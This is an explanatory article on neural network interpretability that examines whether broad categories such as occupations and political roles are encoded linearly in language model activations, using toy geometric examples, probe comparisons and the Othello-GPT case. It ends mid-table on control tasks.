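# Non-linear subspaces for coarse-grained concepts: how neural networks encode broad categories such as occupations and political roles

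## What does it mean to say that a broad category has a linear or a non-linear subspace?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. In a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in the text. Researchers call this list an activation, and in the models they usually study it contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpretability is the study of what information these lists hold and how the network uses it.

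A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so we can study the information in activations by looking at how the points are arranged. Suppose a researcher feeds a model ten thousand short biographies, half of them of politicians, and records the activation at the last word of each, producing a cloud of ten thousand points. The politicians might all lie on one side of the cloud, in a thin slab, along a bend, or in several clumps that share little beyond the label a human gave them. Many tools for detecting a concept or changing a model's behaviour assume that the arrangement is simple.

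"Politician" is a broad category, or coarse-grained concept, because it covers many subtypes, such as senators, mayors and presidents. To measure a concept, researchers usually treat it as a variable with labels. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. Profession is a concept in this sense, and the paper's dataset of biographies has 28 profession labels.

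Researchers usually look for a category in a network's activations by training a probe, a classifier or regressor that predicts the label from the activations while the network stays frozen. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives *w·x + b*. The weights *w* form a vector that defines a direction in activation space. The activation's projection is how far it extends along that direction, and *w·x* equals the projection times the length of *w*. If the probe predicts "politician" whenever the total exceeds zero, it draws one flat boundary through the space. A category is linearly separable when some flat boundary splits it from everything else. Probes built from small neural networks can also draw bent boundaries. A probe's capacity is the range of functions it can learn.

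### Written, read or changed along a direction

Most of the research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. The idea comes from word embeddings, older systems that assign one fixed vector to each word. In these systems, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one gender vector separated both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025, and found little agreement on what the hypothesis claims. A strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, already has counterexamples. A weak version claims only that some features are directions, which is nearly unfalsifiable because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those features.

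*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that a model represents a concept linearly. The first is that the concept corresponds to a direction, so that all pairs like "king" and "queen" differ by multiples of the same vector. The second is that a linear probe can read the concept along a direction, for example to tell whether the next word will be French or English. The third is that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept without affecting others, for example by switching the output from English to French. Changing an activation during a run to see how the output responds is called an intervention, or steering when the aim is to control the output.

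The direction along which a network writes a feature can differ from the right direction for reading it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) express "written" as *f = Az*, where *f* is the activation, *z* lists the strengths of all the features in a text, and each column of *A* is the vector for one feature. "Read" means that each feature has a probe vector *b* for which *b·f* approximates that feature's strength. They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". In invented numbers, suppose the network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (2, 1). A probe for "cat" that reuses the vector (1, 0) returns 2, which is too high because the "happy" vector adds 1. The correct probe is (1, −1), which returns 1 for the happy cat and 0 for a happy dog.

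With two features in two dimensions, a correct linear probe always exists if the two vectors point in different directions. Language models seem to store far more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition, and a correct linear probe is then no longer guaranteed. A classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that if at most *k* of *m* features occur in any one text, a suitable non-linear method can recover them all from on the order of *k* log(*m/k*) dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need more dimensions, a number that grows roughly with the square of *k*. A linear probe could therefore fail even when a model encodes "politician" along a straight direction, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence of curvature.

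Reading and changing also differ, because a probe vector and a steering vector respond in opposite ways to a change of units, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If someone doubles the scale of the first coordinate, the first entry of the steering vector must double, while the first weight of the probe must halve to give the same reading. Both vectors are lists of *d* numbers, but a similarity score between them depends on the choice of units. Park and colleagues showed that a particular rule for measuring angles makes the vectors for writing, reading and changing coincide. Their proof covers concepts with two values, and Lee and colleagues stress that it applies only to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The proof therefore does little to support claims about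 a category with dozens of subtypes.

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims linearity should name the model, the layer, the feature and the texts, and say whether the model uses the feature or a probe can only read it. The choice of feature can change the result. In one of their examples, researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Accuracy was between 62% and 75% when the labels were "black" and "white", which made the code look non-linear, but it reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The same caution applies to "politician", because the label comes from human dictionaries and may not match the distinctions the network encodes.

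### Why "non-linear subspace" is loose usage

In mathematics a subspace is flat by definition, so a "non-linear subspace" does not exist in the strict sense. A subspace is built from all the combinations of a few directions: one direction gives a line, two give a plane, and so on. The result is linear if it passes through the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero, and affine if it is shifted away from the origin. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, write the general case as *{Lq + b}*, where the columns of *L* are the directions, *q* holds the coefficients and *b* is the shift.

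People who call a subspace "non-linear" sometimes mean only that one direction is too few to represent the category. In a footnote to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call their own discoveries "linear" because they lie inside a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" because this subspace has more than one dimension. Other people mean that the activations lie on a curved manifold, a continuous curve or surface that is not itself a flat subspace. Still others mean that no flat boundary separates the category from the rest, which is a statement about probes. Even careful papers use "subspace" loosely. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) defines a "concept subspace" but notes in a footnote that it is not a subspace in the algebraic sense, because it is countable and scaling its points can lead outside it.

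In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated two claims that the company's earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis had combined, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and if a feature's representation is scaled up as the feature grows stronger. Olah considered linear behaviour the deeper property, because most existing methods would need only small changes if features had several dimensions, but researchers would have to start again if features did not combine by addition.

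### A ring in a plane

A circle shows why "multi-dimensional" and "curved" are different claims. It consists of the points (cos θ, sin θ) for every angle θ, with all other coordinates of the activation set to zero. A flat set contains the whole straight line through any two of its points. The circle is curved because the midpoint between two of its points falls inside it, not on it. Yet the smallest flat subspace that contains the circle is a plane. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two objects, *M* for the manifold and *U* for the smallest subspace containing it, which helps avoid confusing them.

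If the points are instead scattered over the entire plane, the cloud needs two directions, just as the ring does, but it is flat. Needing several directions therefore doesn't make a set curved, although a curved set always needs more than one. The word "dimension" is also ambiguous here. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) distinguishes the intrinsic dimension of a curve, which is 1 because one number fixes a position along it, from the extrinsic dimension of the subspace in which the curve lies. The ring has intrinsic dimension 1 and extrinsic dimension 2.

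Engels and colleagues found something like this ring in real models, for the days of the week. The ring is consistent with some versions of the linear hypothesis. A linear probe can read cos θ and sin θ from it without error, and can also pick out a single day, because a straight line can separate one point on a circle from the others. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes this point about Monday, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) states more generally that separability does not require a flat manifold. A linear probe could therefore identify senators almost perfectly even if the offices as a whole lay on a curve.

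The ring can also be described as two ordinary directions whose coefficients are constrained so that their squares always sum to one. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) treats such rings this way, as the result of strongly correlated coefficients on linear directions. Engels and colleagues offer a test for whether the ring is a single two-dimensional feature or a pair of separate directions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude may split in the first way. Dog breeds may split in the second, if the model gives each breed its own direction. The ring can't be split in either way, so it is irreducible. By this standard, a model that gave each political office its own direction would need many dimensions for "politician", but would still contain only a collection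 of one-dimensional features.

### Belonging to a category and having a value inside it

A model may use different geometry to represent whether a person is a politician and which office that person holds. A formula in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) separates these two kinds of information, membership and value. The formula expresses an activation as a sum over features, each of which contributes *ρ·v*. The number *ρ* is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. The unit vector *v* lies in a subspace reserved for that feature, and its direction represents the feature's value. For politicians, *ρ* would encode whether the text concerns one, and *v* would encode which office they hold. The classic one-direction picture is the special case in which *v* never changes, so it can represent membership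 but not value.

The ring shows that the curvature of a category's values does not determine whether a linear probe can detect membership. Suppose the values lie on a ring centred on the origin. Any text outside the category has *ρ* = 0, so it sits at the ring's centre. No straight line separates the centre of a circle from the circle around it. Within that plane, a linear probe can therefore distinguish each value from the others but cannot tell members from non-members, although a probe that measures distance from the centre can. If the ring is lifted off the plane, like a circle of latitude on a globe centred on the origin, all members have the same positive height and all non-members have height zero. A single direction then separates members from non-members, even though the values still lie on a ring.

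The two questions also need different data. A test of membership needs examples from outside the category, and the choice of examples matters because telling politicians from rivers is a different task from telling them from lobbyists. Researchers studying gender can contrast male with female, but "politician" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had the same problem with "is an animal" and extended the theory to concepts without an opposite, which led them to flat-sided shapes called polytopes. A test of value needs only members of the category. Appapogu and colleagues fit their affine subspaces to positive examples alone, with the average activation as the shift *b*. The directions in *L* then describe how animals differ from one another, while much of what animals have in common goes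 into *b*. A researcher who reports only the directions therefore describes the values but may leave out the information about membership.

### Four candidate shapes

The simplest candidate is a single direction. If we ignore what the rest of the text adds, the activation is *x = t·v*, where *v* is a fixed vector and *t* is a number. Politicians lie far along *v*, and everyone else lies near the origin. The subtypes can differ only in *t*, so mayors, senators and presidents would have to fall in a single order along *v*.

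A flat subspace of several dimensions lets the subtypes vary in more ways. Here *x = Lq + b*, and the subspace is like a flat sheet, or its equivalent in more dimensions, on which each office has its own position. Any blend of two offices also lies on the sheet. This hypothesis is easy to confirm by accident, because three points always fit in a plane, and the average activations of 28 professions always fit in a flat subspace of 27 dimensions, for any model. A fit is informative when far fewer dimensions are enough, or when the subspace also contains subtypes that the researcher left out when fitting it.

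On a curved manifold, a concept's representation is *x = φ(z)*, where *z* is the value and *φ* is a continuous, non-linear map. Political offices, for example, might lie along a curve from local to national. Modell and colleagues observe that if a concept has *m* separate values, its representation is just *m* points. Calling those points a curve implies that the positions between them mean something. Olah gives the example of midnight on Tuesday, which lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. It is hard to say what lies between a mayor and a judge, so occupations fit this description less well than dates do. Appapogu and colleagues did not try their curve-fitting methods on animals because the methods require ordered values, such as days or years.

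The last candidate is a set of separate regions, each a local cluster of activations with its own centre and directions of variation. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model an activation in region *k* as *x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise*, where *μₖ* is the centre and the columns of *Wₖ* are the directions of variation. They suggest that a broad concept such as emotions may occupy a group of neighbouring regions. For politicians, senators would occupy one region, where activations might vary by party and state, and monarchs another, where they might vary by dynasty and century. Each region is roughly flat, but no single set of directions describes them all. Many small flat regions can also approximate a curved surface, so comparisons between this model and the others depend heavily on the number of regions.

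The candidates overlap, since a direction is a one-dimensional flat subspace, a ring lies inside a plane, and the islands all lie inside some flat subspace if it is large enough. It therefore helps to ask how well a proposed subspace contains the concept, which Naowarat and colleagues measure with two probes. Retention is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the part of each activation inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the rest. Ideally, retention equals the accuracy on the full activation, and leakage is no better than always guessing the most common label. Low leakage is also the goal of erasure, which changes activations so that a given kind of probe can no longer recover a concept from them. When retention and leakage are both high, the activation encodes the concept in more than one place, so it would be wrong to call the subspace "the" politician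 subspace.

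## Why might a linear description fail for a broad category, and why might it not?

A linear probe has one flat boundary, so how well it can separate a category from everything else depends on how the category's subtypes are arranged. Small examples with invented numbers can illustrate this geometry, but they aren't evidence of where real models represent politicians.

### Many subtypes, one direction

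Suppose "politician" has *k* subtypes and a network gives each its own direction, at right angles to the others. A senator's activation is (1, 0, 0, …), a mayor's is (0, 1, 0, …), and people who are not politicians sit at the origin. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts every activation along every axis. Each subtype on its own is linear. For example, a probe can detect senators by testing whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. It mistakes a non-politician for a senator only when the noise on that coordinate exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million.

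Membership is harder to read. The best single direction for "politician" weights all *k* subtypes equally, so if it has length 1, each of its entries is 1/√*k*. Politicians then score 1/√*k* on average and everyone else averages 0, while the standard deviation of the noise is still 0.1. A threshold halfway between the two averages lies 5/√*k* standard deviations from each. Another method is to score all *k* subtype directions separately and compare the largest score with 0.5.

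| Subtypes (*k*) | Average score of a politician | Accuracy of the best single direction | Accuracy of the largest subtype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 69% | over 99.99% |

This example has no curvature. Without noise, a single direction would separate politicians from everyone else perfectly, because every politician's coordinates add up to 1 and everyone else's add up to 0. Making the category broader only narrows the gap between the two groups, and whether that matters depends on the noise. If the noise were 0.02 instead of 0.1, one direction would separate them almost perfectly even with 25 subtypes.

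Taking the largest score is nearly optimal. The same problem arises in visual search when a target may be at any of several places in a picture. In *Feature reliability determines specificity and transfer of perceptual learning in orientation search*, the optimal rule for a display with 25 places is to compute the evidence for the target at each place, exponentiate each result, average them and take the logarithm. Exponentiation makes the largest term dominate, so the rule works as a soft maximum. In the politician example, the evidence for subtype *i* is 100(*xᵢ* − 0.5), so a rise of 0.1 in one coordinate multiplies its term by about 22,000. The rule in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* adds "absent" to the list of places and picks the option with the highest score. The equivalent rule for politicians would determine membership and value together.

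A probe has to combine several scores to do this. Garg and colleagues point out that if a probe only adds a constant to a single linear score and applies an increasing function, any two groups it separates can already be separated by a threshold on the original score. A network's next layer has many neurons, so it can combine scores. If 25 of them each compute max(0, *xᵢ* − 0.5), their outputs sum to about 0.5 for a politician and almost always exactly 0 for anyone else. One direction in the next layer could then cleanly separate politicians from everyone else, even though no single direction in the previous layer did.

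### A value in the middle

Suppose a network places officials on a line according to the level of government they serve, with local at −1, regional at 0 and national at 1. A single threshold can separate the local or the national officials from the rest, but it can't isolate the regional ones. This is because a linear function's score at the middle point is always the average of its scores at the two ends, so it can't be higher than both or lower than both.

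Adding a second coordinate equal to *x*² bends the line into a parabola. The three points become (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the curvature lets a linear rule, "second coordinate below 0.5", isolate the regional officials. The same method works for longer scales. To pick out level *m*, a linear probe can use the score 2*mx* − *x*², which equals *m*² − (*x* − *m*)² and therefore peaks at *x* = *m*. Seven or even seventy levels of government could each have an accurate linear probe in two dimensions, provided the noise is small enough.

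*Neural population coding*, a review of how groups of brain cells encode information, describes the same effect. If the responses to a set of stimuli lie on a line, decoding them requires complex non-linear operations. Cells that mix their inputs non-linearly spread the responses over more dimensions, so a linear decoder can read them.

A bend does not make every grouping readable by a linear probe, though. A straight line crosses a parabola at most twice, so it can separate levels 3 to 5 from the rest but not levels 1, 3, 5 and 7. Similarly, no linear probe can separate the odd hours on a clock face from the even ones. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested extreme cases of this kind by placing 2*N* points evenly around a circle and giving neighbouring points opposite labels. They trained probes that could use powers and products of the coordinates up to a chosen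 degree. For every *N* from 2 to 8, probes of degree *N* labelled 98.5% to 99.5% of new points correctly. Probes one degree lower performed at chance and could not fit even their training points.

The same geometry applies to membership if the category itself is the middle range of a scale. For example, "regional politician" would be such a category if the network orders politicians by level and the non-members are local and national politicians.

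### Exactly one of two offices

Some categories depend on a combination of facts. One example is people who are either head of state or head of government but not both, a combination logicians call exclusive-or. Let *a* be 1 for a head of state and *b* be 1 for a head of government, with 0 otherwise. The British monarch, at (1, 0), and the British prime minister, at (0, 1), belong to the category. The American president, who holds both offices and is at (1, 1), does not belong, and neither do most people, who are at (0, 0).

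A flat boundary can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. For any linear score, the monarch's and the prime minister's scores add up to the same total as the president's and the ordinary citizen's, because each pair contains each office once. If both members score above the threshold, at least one of the non-members must too. For instance, the rule *a* + *b* > 0.5 wrongly includes the president.

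A trained linear probe may get fewer than three out of four cases right. Lee and Kondor used a random linear map and a shift to place the four combinations of two yes-or-no facts in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe for whether the two facts agreed (exclusive-or with the labels swapped) reached 50.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a probe that could also use squares and products reached 100%. The four cases were equally common, so their effects on the linear weights cancelled and left the weights near zero. The extra dimensions did not help because the four points still lay in one plane.

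The problem disappears if the network stores the product of the two facts as a third coordinate, *c* = *ab*, which is 1 only for people who hold both offices. This moves the president to (1, 1, 1), lifting one corner of the square out of its plane, and leaves the others at *c* = 0. The score *a* + *b* − 2*c* is then 1 for the monarch and the prime minister and 0 for the president and the citizen, so a threshold of 0.5 gets all four right. Brains may use a similar solution. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the rewarded direction depended on the exclusive-or of two cues. A linear decoder can read that direction from cells that combine the cues non-linearly, but not from cells that each respond to only one cue.

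The size of the product feature also matters. If the network stores *c* at a tenth of its size, the probe must use a weight of −20 instead of −2, which amplifies the noise in that coordinate tenfold. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found a milder version of this in a toy network. A linear probe could read both a single feature and an exclusive-or, but its largest weight was 4 for the single feature and about 13 for the exclusive-or. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the simple feature.

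The toy result is relevant to Samuel Marks's 2024 claim that linear probes can often read exclusive-ors of features from language models. The evidence is mixed. In the replies to *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one person who tried to reproduce the effect got over 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, which a probe for "*a* or *b*" can reach without any product feature. Another commenter suggested that a model computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, which would leave a faint trace of the product in the activation even if the model didn't use it.

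Most broad categories don't have this structure. "Politician" means roughly "senator or mayor or president or …", and an "or" of readable features needs only one flat boundary, although the first example showed that the margin can be thin. Lee and Kondor compared several ways of combining statements in two small Pythia language models. They trained a separate probe for each of three statements and combined the probes' scores. "And" and majority vote needed only a linear combination at every layer they tested, while exclusive-or needed products of two scores and its three-way version needed products of three. Because the combining step received only these scores, the experiment measures how hard each combination is and can't show whether the models had stored an exclusive-or elsewhere in the activation.

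Exclusive-or is more likely to matter for relations. A subject agrees with its verb if both are singular or both are plural, and two politicians in a two-party system are allies if both belong to one party or both to the other. For subject–verb agreement, Lee and Kondor measured how often a probe scores a random matching pair above a random mismatched pair. Linear combinations of scores did this 73% to 76% of the time, and a probe that could multiply two linear scores did it 90% to 96% of the time.

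### Which of 28 professions?

A direction can also fail to represent the value inside a category, such as the specific profession. 28 professions always fit in 27 dimensions, and they span all 27 if they are in general position, meaning that none lies in the flat subspace through the others. More generally, *K* points in general position span *K* − 1 dimensions.

If, as before, a network puts the 28 professions in the biographies dataset at right angles to one another, at distance 1 from the origin, any two are √2 apart, or 14 times the noise. Projecting them on one direction places them all along a line. Even with the best possible spacing, neighbours among *K* professions are then only √(12/(*K*(*K*² − 1))) apart, which is 0.45 for four professions, 0.11 for ten and 0.02 for 28. With 28, the noise of 0.1 blurs each profession into its neighbours, and guessing the nearest profession from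 the projection is right about 13% of the time.

The failure comes from using a single direction, not from linearity, because 28 linear probes, one for each profession, would make almost no errors. The failure also applies only to value, since a single direction may still be enough for membership.

The same abundance of dimensions can make a linear probe look better than it should. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* notes that the number of classifications a linear classifier can make grows exponentially with the dimension of the code. For example, seven values can be divided into two labelled groups in 128 ways. Thresholds can produce 14 of these divisions if the values lie on a line. Flat boundaries can produce 44 if the values lie on a parabola, and all 128 if they are in general position in six dimensions.

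Meaningless categories then become linearly readable too. With the 28 professions above, a single direction can separate any 14 from the other 14 with 97% accuracy, even if one group is a random mix that includes mayors, dentists and violinists. A successful linear probe for "politician" may therefore have learned only a list of subtypes. Leaving one subtype out of training can reveal this. If the subtypes lie at right angles, a probe trained on 24 kinds of politician gives the 25th an average score of 0, the same as a non-politician. If the probe recognises the missing subtype, that subtype must share something with the others.

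### What the subtypes share

Real subtypes such as senators and mayors appear in similar contexts, so their directions are unlikely to be at right angles. If each politician in the first example has a component of 0.5 along a common direction *v*, in addition to the unit vector for their own office, the projection on *v* is 0.5 for every kind of politician and 0 for everyone else. A threshold of 0.25 gives about 99% accuracy however many subtypes there are, and it also works for offices that weren't in the probe's training data.

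Averaging the subtypes is a simple way to find *v*, the direction they share. The average over *k* subtypes keeps the full 0.5 along *v*, but the parts specific to each office largely cancel, leaving a remainder of length 1/√*k*, which is 0.2 for 25 subtypes and 0.1 for 100. Breadth helps the linear description here, because averaging more subtypes brings the result closer to what they have in common.

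Averaging cancels the parts specific to each member only if those parts are unrelated to one another. If most of the politicians in the dataset are men, or most of their biographies mention an election, the average also keeps those features, and the probe may partly detect gender or mentions of elections. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why a network would create a shared part, although one theory derives coarse splits from the statistics of which words occur together.

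### What the last layer requires

The strongest reason to expect linear structure comes from how language models choose words. Recent work such as *MultiHashFormer* (2026) still gives the standard formula, in which the probability of word *w* is

*P(w) = exp(h·g_w) / Σ exp(h·g_u)*

Here *h* is the activation after the last layer, *g_w* is a fixed vector for the word *w*, and the sum runs over all words *u* in the vocabulary. When we divide the probabilities of two words, the sum cancels:

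*log(P(politician) / P(chemist)) = h·(g_politician − g_chemist)*

The right-hand side is a linear probe that the model already contains. Suppose a model reads a biography followed by "By profession, she is a" and gives "politician" a higher probability than "chemist" when the person is a politician, and a lower one when she is a chemist. A flat boundary in the last layer then separates politicians from chemists exactly as accurately as those probabilities do. The argument applies to membership in a category when a single word names the whole category, and to the value within it when the words are "senator" and "mayor".

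The guarantee is weaker when there are many rival words. "Politician" is the model's top choice only if it scores higher than every other word, and each comparison sets a flat boundary. Together these boundaries enclose a region with flat sides, but no single boundary need separate that region from everything else. The model may also predict a subtype instead, such as "senator" or "mayor". The probability that the next word is some kind of politician then depends on a sum of exponentials over the subtypes, which is the same soft maximum as in visual search, rather than on a single linear score.

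In Park and colleagues' account, moving the activation along a single vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats. They proved that such a vector must have the same dot product, *b*, with every animal word and a dot product of 0 with every other word, given a suitable choice of origin. Adding *α* times the vector therefore multiplies the odds of an animal word by exp(*αb*) and leaves the ratio of the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" unchanged. Under the paper's rule for measuring angles, the differences between subtypes are at right angles to the category vector, so whether a word names an animal and which animal it names are encoded in separate directions. The theorem assumes that the vector exists, and Park and colleagues expect training to produce only an approximation of it.

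A linear output layer can't rank some sets of words above all others. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, considered a sentence about a jester who must bow first to either a woman or a king. The next word should be "woman" or "king". But if the word vectors satisfy king + woman = queen + man, the scores of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as the scores of "queen" and "man" for every activation, so the model can't rank both correct words above both wrong ones. This is the exclusive-or problem again, since "king" and "woman" are each royal or female, but not both.

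In real models the equation holds only approximately. Chang and McCallum calculated an example in which the two sides differ by a vector shorter than 0.01 and the activation has length at most 20. Even with that difference, the model can't give both "king" and "woman" scores of at least 0.3 while keeping "queen" and "man" below 0.2.

The output formula therefore guarantees a linear reading of a category only to the extent that the model can output the category's name, and only at positions where that name is a plausible next word. "Head of state", for example, takes several words, so the formula has no single vector for it. After the last word of a biography, the next word may be "She", and the formula does not require the last activation to hold any information about her profession.

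Lee and Kondor proved that if two models give identical scores to all words on all inputs, an invertible linear map turns the last-layer activations of one into those of the other. The proof assumes that both models' activations have the same number of dimensions and use all of them. Such a map keeps flat boundaries flat, so a category that is linearly separable in the last layer of one model is also linearly separable in the last layer of the other.

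Neither result carries over to the middle layers, because the layers after them can still straighten a curve or combine separate directions. There is some reason to expect linear structure there too. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer can use a linearly readable feature efficiently, since each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. But the 25 neurons in the first example needed only one layer to combine 25 separate offices into a single direction. A middle layer could therefore keep those offices separate, with no good direction for "politician", and the model could still produce the word at the end.

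## How does the strength of the probe change the answer?

Researchers who suspect a non-linear encoding often train both a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on the same activations. The MLP is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers between its input and output. If it predicts occupation more accurately than the linear probe, that doesn't prove the model encodes occupation non-linearly, because the MLP may compute the category from simpler features that the model stores along straight directions.

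A larger probe can be more accurate even when the activations contain no curve, as in the earlier example with 25 kinds of politician, each along its own direction. The best single direction separated politicians from everyone else with 84% accuracy. Suppose a probe has five hidden neurons, each of which adds up the coordinates of five offices and responds only when the total is high enough. If the probe labels anyone who activates a neuron as a politician, it is right about 97% of the time. With 25 neurons, one for each office, it is right over 99.99% of the time.

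*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes a property that activations encode from one that a probe can merely compute from them. It also says that a very flexible probe may fit noise.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known case is the Othello network mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million random but legal games, written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Training reduced the rate at which the model's top choice for the next move was illegal from 93% to 0.01%. The rate was still only 0.02% when the training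 data left out every game that began with one of the four possible openings, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% to 29% mislabelled by linear probes on an untrained network. An MLP probe mislabelled 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. When the researchers adjusted the activations until the MLP probe's output showed a different disc on a chosen square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. They concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

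In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes neurons that fired on every other move. One responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the neuron detected an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) retrained the linear probes with labels relative to the player about to move.

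| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Linear probes failed on the original labels because of how a disc's colour depends on whose turn it is. Let *s* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc is black when *s·m* = 1 and white when *s·m* = −1, so its colour is an exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. If the model stores *m* along a direction, about half of the discs of each colour have *m* = 1 and half have *m* = −1. Both colours therefore average roughly zero along that direction, and a linear probe can detect little except whether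 a square is empty. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that the linear probes reached.

Nanda suspects that the MLP probe read both facts from the activation and combined them itself. In support of this, a linear probe for black and white becomes almost perfect when trained only on odd-numbered moves, where *s* never changes. The same probe also works reasonably well on even-numbered moves if its answers are reversed.

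The new directions also worked for interventions. Nanda and colleagues changed the state of one square in each of 1,000 positions and counted the errors in the model's predicted set of legal moves. Flipping a disc's colour by adding a single vector left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method based on the MLP probe and 2.72 with no intervention. The earlier success with a non-linear probe therefore showed that the model used the information, but not that it encoded the information non-linearly. The earlier method may have worked because, for a given player to move, pushing an activation along the "mine" direction also changes the colour that the MLP predicts.

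Before this result, according to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a truly non-linear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same linear representation in a separately trained network, and even in a single-layer version.

### Recasting an occupation

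For politicians, the equivalent change would be to replace a fixed label with one that depends on context. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is trained on decades of news from a country where two parties, Red and Blue, alternate in power. It might store whether a politician is in government or in opposition, because that predicts who announces policies and who criticises them, and separately store which party governs at the time. "Red" would then be an exclusive-or of these two features, just like "black" in Othello. A linear probe for party would fail on the full archive. A probe trained on articles from a single government would succeed on those articles, but its predictions would reverse after a change of power. A real model may well store party directly too, but a researcher could run this test on any archive with dates.

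Occupation labels usually describe a person, but a model processes one passage at a time. Ronald Reagan was an actor before he was a president, so a passage about his films may produce an activation that looks like an actor's. If the dataset always labels him a politician, a linear probe that predicts "actor" would seem to be wrong. A large MLP probe could match the label by memorising his name, and its higher accuracy would look like evidence of a more complex encoding. Labelling each passage with the occupation it describes might remove the gap between the two probes. A profile of a journalist may also mention several senators, so "the subject is a politician" and "the text mentions a politician" need separate labels.

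Relabeling Othello pieces as "mine" and "theirs" let a linear probe read the board, but no single relabeling is likely to do the same for "politician", because that concept is closer to an "or" than an exclusive-or. Splitting it into facts such as "holds elected office", "belongs to a party" and "works in government" might help. If a linear probe can read each of these, an MLP could build "politician" from them.

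Recasting also lets a researcher keep trying labels until one happens to fit. The Othello labels are convincing because they came from the behaviour of a neuron, explained why probes reversed between odd and even moves, and worked in interventions. But it isn't always clear which label is the natural one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of gravity with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

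### Control tasks

Besides computing a category, a probe can memorise which examples belong to it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or adverb, from activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and keeping it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Senate" might always count as an adverb, for example. Knowledge of grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as

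*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
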